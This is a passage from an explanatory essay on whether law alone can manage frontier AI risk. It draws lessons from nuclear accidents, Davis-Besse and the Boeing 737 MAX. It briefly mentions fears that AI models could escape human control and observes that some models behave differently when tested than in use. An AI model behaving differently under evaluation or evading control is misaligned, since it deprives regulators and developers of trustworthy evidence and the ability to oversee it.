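# Can government regulation alone manage the risks of advanced AI?

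## Why a law may be needed and still not be enough

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those close behind them. The leading developers (companies that train such models) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a novice make a biological weapon. Many researchers also fear that models could escape human control. The debate over regulation is about who should guard against these outcomes and what powers they should have.

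One way to manage the risks of advanced AI is statutory regulation, meaning binding rules, based in law, that a public body can enforce. Governments began moving towards this in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists early steps, including voluntary commitments by American developers, a US executive order with reporting duties, a British institute for AI safety and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. By 2026 the idea had wide support. According to an article in the legal affairs publication Lawfare, 80 per cent of American adults thought the government should regulate AI safety even if that meant slower progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release.

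Many people who want such laws still expect them to fall short. They think a law works only if the regulator understands the technology well enough to judge a developer's safety claims for itself. The developer also needs a safety culture, meaning shared habits of putting safety first, reporting bad news and acting on it, even when no inspector is looking. If either is missing, a company can meet every requirement on paper and still release something dangerous.

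### Why voluntary promises fall short

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the company that built it. Economists call such a cost an externality. The developer collects the revenue from an early release, while a hospital that loses its records or a city that suffers an outbreak bears the losses. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the damage, but only after it has happened, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

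Competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. If one developer spends three extra months on tests and its rival does not, the rival gets the customers, so each has a reason to test less than it would under a rule that applied to everyone. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* described the result as a race to the bottom, in which some firms cut corners and society bears the consequences. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the same phrase and have argued that common industry practices, alongside government oversight, could help avoid such a race, as Borak reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026).

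Voluntary promises are not enough because developers do not reliably make or keep them. In 2026, according to Lawfare, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and nothing required it to join. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, accuses developers of backsliding on safety commitments over the previous year. Developers in the United States can submit models for testing to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, points out that they can withdraw at any time.

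The most prominent recent promise is the accord that President Trump and leaders of several AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later, but for now the accord is voluntary, and some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord needs to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

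The argument for going further is older than the accord. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early version. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They based their case on three properties of frontier models. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and users keep finding new ones after release. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, significantly improved its performance. Second, safeguards against misuse are unreliable because attackers keep looking for ways round them. Third, models can spread quickly. After Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered researchers access, users put its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites within a week. Rules that cover only sensitive uses of AI, such as in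 policing or power supply, would therefore miss part of the danger, so the authors wanted regulation to cover development as well.

The paper proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for setting safety standards that includes outside experts and consumer representatives and allows frequent revision. The second is visibility for regulators, through reports from developers, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is compliance, for which the paper describes increasingly strict measures, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can name and fine offenders, to a licence that a developer must hold before releasing a model, or even before training one. The paper considers requiring a licence for training because thieves can steal a model before release, and a company can use a model internally without ever releasing it. It considers licences suitable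 only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. It describes self-regulation as an important first step, but unlikely to be enough.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the current version of the case in a series of articles for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Wheeler considers how to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. A month later, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

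At the G7 summit of June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body. Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) advises governments to accept the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help the companies write the standards, and the standards should be binding, since "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Wheeler cites two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, can blacklist those who do not comply, and national regulators enforce the Basel III rules on bank capital. Wheeler also wants standards for how companies treat competitors and the public, though he expects the companies to prefer purely technical ones.

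The financial precedents show that international standards can be enforced, but they are less helpful on how to measure risk. A banking supervisor starts from accounts and an agreed definition of capital, whereas AI regulators have no equally settled measure of how dangerous a model is.

### What a regulator has to be able to do

To prevent a harm, a regulator has to see the risk, understand it, decide in time and have the power to act. A statute can grant that power directly, but it only partly helps with the other three.

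Regulators have trouble seeing the risk because developers hold most of the information and may not know what their own models can do. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops in 2023, proposed starting with a register of frontier models. Developers would report the computing power that went into each model, key facts about its training data, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and their safety and security practices. Even deciding which models belong in the register is awkward. A threshold of computing power is easy to measure, but it gives developers a reason to count computing power in ways that keep their models below the threshold, much as the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000 led many customers to split large sums into smaller ones.

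A full register is of little use to an agency that cannot interpret it. Toner and Fist thought American agencies lacked capacity on frontier AI, and they worried about developers "grading their own homework". Part of the difficulty is money. CAISI had a budget of $15 million in 2026, which Third Way considers too little for reliable, systematic assessment. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a 2024 interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, Wheeler's complaint about the existing agencies went beyond money to their culture, structure and personnel.

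Ignorance also exposes an agency to regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Officials who cannot check a company's claim have to trust it or ask the company to explain it, and after some years they may see the problem as the company does. Anderljung and colleagues name weak expertise as a cause of both capture and feeble enforcement. Their remedies include independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and a cooling-off period before former officials may work for companies they regulated.

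Timing a law is also difficult. By February 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI, and state legislators had introduced about 1,200. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, wants rules but warns that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Waiting is also risky, because a model may be in use around the world before anyone has agreed on a rule for it. Anderljung and colleagues saw the same dilemma, and recommended that governments invest early in standards and tests so that stricter rules could build on them.

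A statute makes the most difference to a government's legal powers. A government without a suitable law may still intervene, but it has to improvise. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, a step that Third Way treats as an example of ad hoc governance. Even clear powers have limits, because a fine comes after the harm and no court order can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. In a sceptical paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin also argues that no jurisdiction acting alone can constrain what capabilities exist.

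Even a regulator with all of these abilities would be absent for most of the decisions that matter. An engineer notices an odd result during training and either reports it or blames a faulty test. A team that checks a model for dangerous capabilities decides how hard to look. A manager with a launch date decides whether a worrying finding is serious enough to delay the launch. No agency could be present for all of these decisions, so the outcome depends on the company's safety culture, a term that nuclear safety experts introduced after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

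Outsiders find safety culture difficult to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organisations, which blame and deny, through reactive and bureaucratic ones, to those that look for hidden weaknesses before an accident reveals them. Bureaucratic companies are especially difficult for a regulator to judge because their paperwork may be in perfect order. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine how an organisation behaves as well as whether it has policies.

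Most companies' written commitments on risk culture are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are published documents setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 scored 10 per cent or lower. Anthropic, which commits to regular security training, scored 50 per cent. These grades measure what companies have written, and a company may well behave better or worse than its document. For instance, a commitment to security training is weak evidence of whether staff can bring bad news to senior leaders.

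A legislature also cannot create a safety culture simply by ordering one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a component that an organisation can install with a predictable effect on risk. On this account, culture shapes which safety measures people regard as available and legitimate, but people still have to take them. A law can give a safety culture limited support, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

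### Three ways to write a rule

How much a law relies on knowledge and culture depends on how its rules are written. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by when the government intervenes in a company's work: when the company plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches society.

A rule about action prescribes a method. Schuett and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily, but the method may go out of date or may never have been adequate, so a developer can comply while its model remains dangerous. Officials need most of the technical understanding at the start, when they choose the method.

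A rule about output prescribes a result and leaves the means to the company. It might forbid the release of any model that gives a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. To avoid learning from an attack that a model breaks the rule, someone has to test it before release, and tests can mislead. Models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use, and a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability will probably miss it. A regulator without technical understanding cannot tell whether a test that found no danger was thorough. Where the company's own staff run the tests and choose what to report, the regulator also depends on the company's safety culture.

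A rule about planning requires the company to manage its own risk. Such a law could require a developer to write a safety framework, follow it, and submit a safety case before each release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes a legal precedent in the British offshore energy industry, where operators have had to produce safety cases under 1992 regulations.

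Food safety shows how such a regime works. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a routine known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture adopted a rule requiring each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points at which it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. Plants chose their own limits and procedures and did not need approval in advance, but inspectors could read their plans and records and take their own samples.

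Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based rules suit industries in which companies differ from one another and results are hard to monitor. Frontier AI fits that description, and Coglianese and Crum recommend the approach for AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a summary of their paper by the Society for Risk Analysis, says fixed prescriptions would work less well partly because AI is so varied. Coglianese and Lazer also describe a drawback of management-based rules. It is unclear what counts as good management, so officials must judge each plan on its merits. A meat inspector who thinks a plant's records look too good can have a laboratory test the meat, but an AI regulator largely lacks such a fallback. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues and Toner and Fist both found that there was no agreed set of tests that could serve this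 purpose for a frontier model.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and move towards detailed rules as knowledge improves. They say this advice assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators, despite their limited expertise, can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The advice depends heavily on this assumption about regulators, which seems plausible only if their expertise is not too limited. Schuett and colleagues therefore also recommend close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' capacity. If a government adopted the principles and neglected the capacity, developers would in effect decide for themselves what the principles mean.

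### Rival views and five questions

Put loosely, the claim that law is necessary but insufficient is close to a truism, since no law achieves anything by itself. The version worth testing is stronger: without technical understanding and a safety culture, a law will fail in the serious cases, which are the ones it exists for. That could be wrong. A law may help to create the conditions it needs. Toner and Fist hoped that a register of models would act as a "seed crystal" for expertise inside government, and a company that faces heavy fines has a reason to want bad news early. (It also has a reason to keep bad news out of writing.)

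*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) puts legislation first, arguing that only swift action by Congress can restore public trust in AI. Others would start with company governance, because they think outside rules achieve little until boards and managers can control their own organisations. Some prefer light or voluntary rules, including a writer in City Journal, a policy magazine, who considers self-regulation the most promising path to sensible measures. Still others think no set of rules can make continued development safe enough, and want governments to stop it.

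Experience in older industries, and the short record of frontier AI, can help to decide between these views. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who had legal power over the danger, and did it include the power to stop the activity?
2. Who had the knowledge to recognise the danger: the company, the regulator, both or neither?
3. What happened to bad news inside the company, from the person who first noticed a problem to the people who could act on it?
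4. How fast did the rules respond, compared with the speed at which the technology or the danger was changing?
5. What would have changed the outcome: stronger powers, a better-informed regulator, different habits in the company, or more time?

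## Nuclear power: how regulators came to look for a safety culture

The nuclear industry has long had much of the oversight that advocates of AI regulation want. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order an operator to shut a reactor down. In 2004 it had about 2,900 employees and a budget of $626 million to oversee 104 reactors. Serious accidents and near misses have still happened in the United States and abroad, and investigators have repeatedly traced them to how people at the companies and regulators thought and behaved.

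### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter appointed, concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Besides the operators, it faulted regulators and engineers, who had studied dramatic failures, such as the break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive those would cope with anything smaller. But small failures happen more often, and they develop slowly, so the outcome depends on whether people understand what they are seeing.

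The President's Commission also criticised the rules for being so long and complex that complying with them took immense effort. The industry and the NRC, it said, had come to treat compliance as if it were safety. "Regulations alone cannot assure safety", the commission wrote. It still recommended that a new agency set strict standards, and that the industry also set and police standards of its own.

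### Resident inspectors and peer review

The NRC had begun to station inspectors permanently at plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Inspectors had previously travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site. NRC staff told the commissioners that these inspectors therefore had to put considerable trust in the operators' records. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the NRC began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974 and assigned 20 to plants in 1978. The accident sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

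The industry's own response was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in 1979 and fund through membership dues. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each site, watch people work, and compare what they see with standards that often exceed legal requirements. The plant receives a written report and a numerical rating, and the team discusses the plant's safety culture with the company's chief executive. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on these teams.

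INPO has no legal powers, but if a company ignores its findings, INPO can take the matter to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Members accept this pressure because an accident at one plant damages all of them. They also keep the reports confidential, which probably makes staff franker with the visitors but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is strict. INPO encourages individual plants to show their results to the NRC.

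American plants improved a great deal under these arrangements. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant ran at 63 per cent of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at more than 91 per cent, and most plants had none of these shutdowns in a year. These figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was also changing its oversight and a reactor that runs without interruption earns more money. Jeff Place, speaking for INPO in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives most of the credit to the operators' own teams.

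Others have seen INPO as a model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential inquiry, said the inquiry might recommend a similar body for the oil industry. Claims Journal (2010) reported that he wanted such a body only in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Chernobyl and the definition of safety culture

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the review meeting that followed.

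Staff who only follow procedures have no protection when a procedure is missing. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* describes a 1991 Soviet report which found that the operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition, but had not violated several vital operating policies, because nobody had set those policies out. The report also found that nobody had told the operating organisation how important one of the reactor's safety margins was.

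INSAG defined "safety culture" five years after the accident, in the IAEA report *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. The term means the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure that, as "an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers formal structures as well as attitudes, and INSAG applied the idea to both regulators and operators. INSAG thought good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically.

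Since nobody can observe an attitude directly, INSAG proposed looking for its visible effects, such as adequate staffing, clear responsibilities and managers who respond to questions. It expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions they could use to examine themselves. It did not intend the list as a pass-or-fail test for plants.

American regulators were slow to adopt the idea. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners decided to infer the quality of a plant's management from the plant's performance, and stopped funding a method of assessing management directly. They reasoned that a regulator should judge results and leave management to the company. Four years later, a plant with excellent results came close to a major accident.

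### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie in Ohio, is a pressurised water reactor. Hot water circulates under high pressure through a steel vessel that holds the fuel, and a steel cap about six inches thick closes the top. The water contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Some of the metal tubes that pass through the cap cracked, water leaked out, and the acid ate into the steel. In March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple. It went all the way through the steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the plant would have relied on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

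*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, is the fullest account of the regulator's part. There had been signs of trouble for years. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust turned up in the filters too. Workers had to clean the air coolers 28 times in under three years, which they had seldom needed to do before. NRC inspectors knew about all of this and in 1999 described it as a "distraction to plant personnel". The rate of unexplained leakage had risen to several times its old level but was still well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later calculated that the leak that caused the cavity was about a fortieth of that limit.

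In 2000, according to a FirstEnergy official, one of the two resident inspectors saw photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time. The NRC had much of the knowledge needed to recognise the problem, but that knowledge had not reached the inspectors responsible for the plant. The agency had been aware of boric acid corrosion since at least 1979 and had written to all operators of such reactors about it in 1988, yet the regional inspector who oversaw the plant's vessel head inspection in 2000 had not heard of these letters. In 1999 the NRC had also closed the office that collected lessons from operating experience, although that office had not treated the problem as urgent.

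Davis-Besse's good record made matters worse. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, and it inspected and questioned good performers less. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that, on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top plants and reported how severe the corrosion was. Three Mile Island had also received respectable grades before its accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

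FirstEnergy responded to warning signs by cleaning rather than investigating, and it made the repeated cleaning of the coolers a routine job. For more than a decade it put off a modification that would have let workers inspect the vessel head properly, mainly because of the cost. In 2000 workers removed only as much acid as the schedule for restarting the plant allowed, and records wrongly showed the cleaning as complete. GAO found that staff sometimes did not report equipment problems because the person who reported a problem often had to solve it.

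### Why the shutdown came late

In spring 2001, inspectors at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found large cracks running round several nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down FirstEnergy's plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

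The NRC had the power to order a shutdown, but it believed it could not do so on the ground of a leak without direct proof of one, which it could get only if the plant shut down. It also estimated the risk of continued operation. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplying the two gave about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under the guidance it was using, the NRC would normally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000. GAO's consultants thought even this estimate was too low, because it left out corrosion, and too uncertain to be of much use. In a letter to GAO, the NRC (2004) denied that the risk had exceeded the levels it generally accepted. Its officials pointed out that the extra operation would last only seven weeks.

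The NRC's own Inspector General concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this on behalf of the commissioners. He argued that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the cracks posed no significant danger for those few weeks, that the inspection proved their forecast of the cracks right, and that blaming them for corrosion they did not know about was hindsight. GAO found no records that could settle whether cost was the motive, partly because the NRC had not documented its main meetings. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision: NRC Has a Brain, But No Spine* expressed the view of the decision's opponents that the agency lacked nerve rather than knowledge.

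Meserve was right about the cracks, but the forecast did not cover the more serious danger, which was corrosion. The delay probably mattered less than the signs missed in previous years, since an inspection in December would have found an already large cavity. The NRC's investigators thought the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. (In 2007, the NRC learned of a study that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute, which suggested that the cavity could have formed within weeks, but this contradicted the company's own earlier analysis.) The NRC deserves some credit, because workers found the cavity while repairing cracks revealed by an inspection it had requested.

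The NRC had also relied on false information. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly misled the agency while arguing for the delay. The company agreed to pay $28 million, and a jury convicted two of the three men charged. The NRC separately fined the company more than $5 million, which the agency describes as its largest fine ever. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more, about $640 million. On financial grounds alone, the company should have looked for the corrosion early, but it did not. This is evidence against the hope that large penalties alone will make a company want to hear bad news.

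The NRC examined the plant's safety culture before allowing a restart, then required an independent assessment every year for five years. But when GAO recommended that it look for early signs of declining safety at all plants, the NRC objected that this would amount to managing the plants. By 2014, however, it had named weak safety culture as a root cause of the corrosion and had changed its inspections to detect such weaknesses.

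### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 an independent commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO. Both the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this and did not make it do so. It also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A better-trained inspector might have changed the outcome at Davis-Besse, but the regulator at Fukushima needed independence. Japan created a separate nuclear regulator in 2012.

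### Whether anyone can measure it

A regulator looking for a safety culture needs a way to recognise one. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, notes that there is still no universal definition and lists versions ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". Critics object that nobody can fairly enforce anything so vague. They also suspect that investigators discover a bad culture only after an accident, when they know where to look.

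GAO reported that by 2004 regulators in several countries, including Brazil, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, examined safety culture at nuclear plants or reviewed the operators' own assessments. Canada's regulator said it did so partly because management and human performance are among the leading causes of unplanned events at nuclear sites. An advisory group to the IAEA suggested checking whether workloads are reasonable, whether training is sufficient, whether responsibility for safety is clear and whether managers stress safety in meetings. But severe accidents are too rare to show whether such checks prevent them.

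Another method is to survey the staff. FirstEnergy surveyed its employees and contractors in November 2003, while Davis-Besse was still shut, and about 17 per cent of employees believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people at a well-run plant would have given the same answer. The NRC saw significant improvement in the plant's safety culture that December, but was concerned about whether it would last.

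A survey can tell a regulator where to look more closely, but it is a poor basis for a penalty, partly because employees may answer differently if they know the company could lose its licence over their answers. Records of behaviour are harder to fake. In 2003 NRC officials discussed counting how often a problem recurs at a plant, how long repairs take and how many temporary fixes are in place. At Davis-Besse, such a count would have picked up the problem with the coolers well before anyone found the cavity. This is not entirely hindsight, because GAO had reported in 1986, 1995 and 1997 on the need to assess how well plants were managed. But nobody has shown how many safe plants the same indicators would have flagged by mistake.

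### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies do the most dangerous work, their own staff see the evidence first, and an accident could harm people far away. The lesson of the resident inspectors therefore applies to the evaluators who now work inside some AI companies. Being on site is of limited use to them if they cannot interpret what they see or have no colleague to ask. INPO is a less certain guide for the industry-funded bodies that some Americans propose for AI, because its members lend each other staff and share their mistakes. Electricity companies can do this more easily than developers racing to release similar products.

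The two industries differ most in how well people understand the technology. Engineers knew that boric acid corrodes steel, but the NRC failed to apply that knowledge. After the discovery at Oconee, the industry and the NRC could sort all 69 reactors of the same general type by their likelihood of cracking, using little more than operating time and temperature. No comparable method exists for identifying which AI models are likely to share a dangerous behaviour found in one. Some AI models also behave differently when they are tested, whereas inspecting steel does not change how it corrodes.

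Nuclear regulators have also had more time. The NRC first licensed reactors to run for 40 years, and many in service in 2004 dated from the 1970s, so a lesson from one plant could protect others for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Even in this slower industry, regulators must work constantly to stay competent. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, calls on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better as it prepares for a large increase in applications for advanced reactors. In a letter that month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had considered the combined effect on safety of rewriting dozens of regulations while reorganising itself and revising its oversight of reactors.

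## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company's knowledge

People most often propose aviation as the model for AI testing. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. Amodei wants a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers might work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

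The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Two inquiries cover most of what went wrong. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic congressional staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The committee judges Boeing much more harshly, but the two accounts are consistent.

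### Delegated certification

Congress first allowed officials to delegate certification work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule made it easier to delegate to whole companies. Boeing received this delegated authority in 2009. Selected Boeing employees check designs, witness tests and decide whether parts of an aircraft comply with the rules. Boeing pays them, but they represent the FAA while doing this work and must act independently of the company.

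Delegation gives a regulator expertise that its own staff lack. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, most aviation authorities delegate, and this does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA was poorly equipped to stay that involved. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. The FAA at first let Boeing's delegates accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. It also delegated safety documents it had originally kept for itself, including some on the software that later caused the crashes.

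The delegates were less independent than the system assumed. In 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed them. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its procedures, Boeing also told delegates to try to solve problems inside the company before taking them to the FAA's experts.

### What MCAS did and how it changed

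The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

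MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. The rules for new versions of old aircraft helped hide this weakness, because they required Boeing to examine only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to examine how they might affect MCAS.

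The first version of MCAS dealt with tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly at low speed, close to a stall. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

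Teal also did not know that in a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had found the result "catastrophic". In its safety case, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, because FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should be able to correct.

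The FAA had let Boeing rely on the four-second figure, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. The three-second part went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected a fault.

Boeing's risk estimate had another weakness. Boeing classed one failure of MCAS as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of flight conditions. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then be low enough. The reviewers thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

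### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates agreed to this.

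In March 2016, hours after its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Several people at Boeing saw the danger. In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, and the delegate did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four delegates knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

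In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant that built the MAX, wrote to its general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Five weeks later Pierson met the manager and said that the armed forces would stop production in such circumstances. By Pierson's account, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing later increased production.

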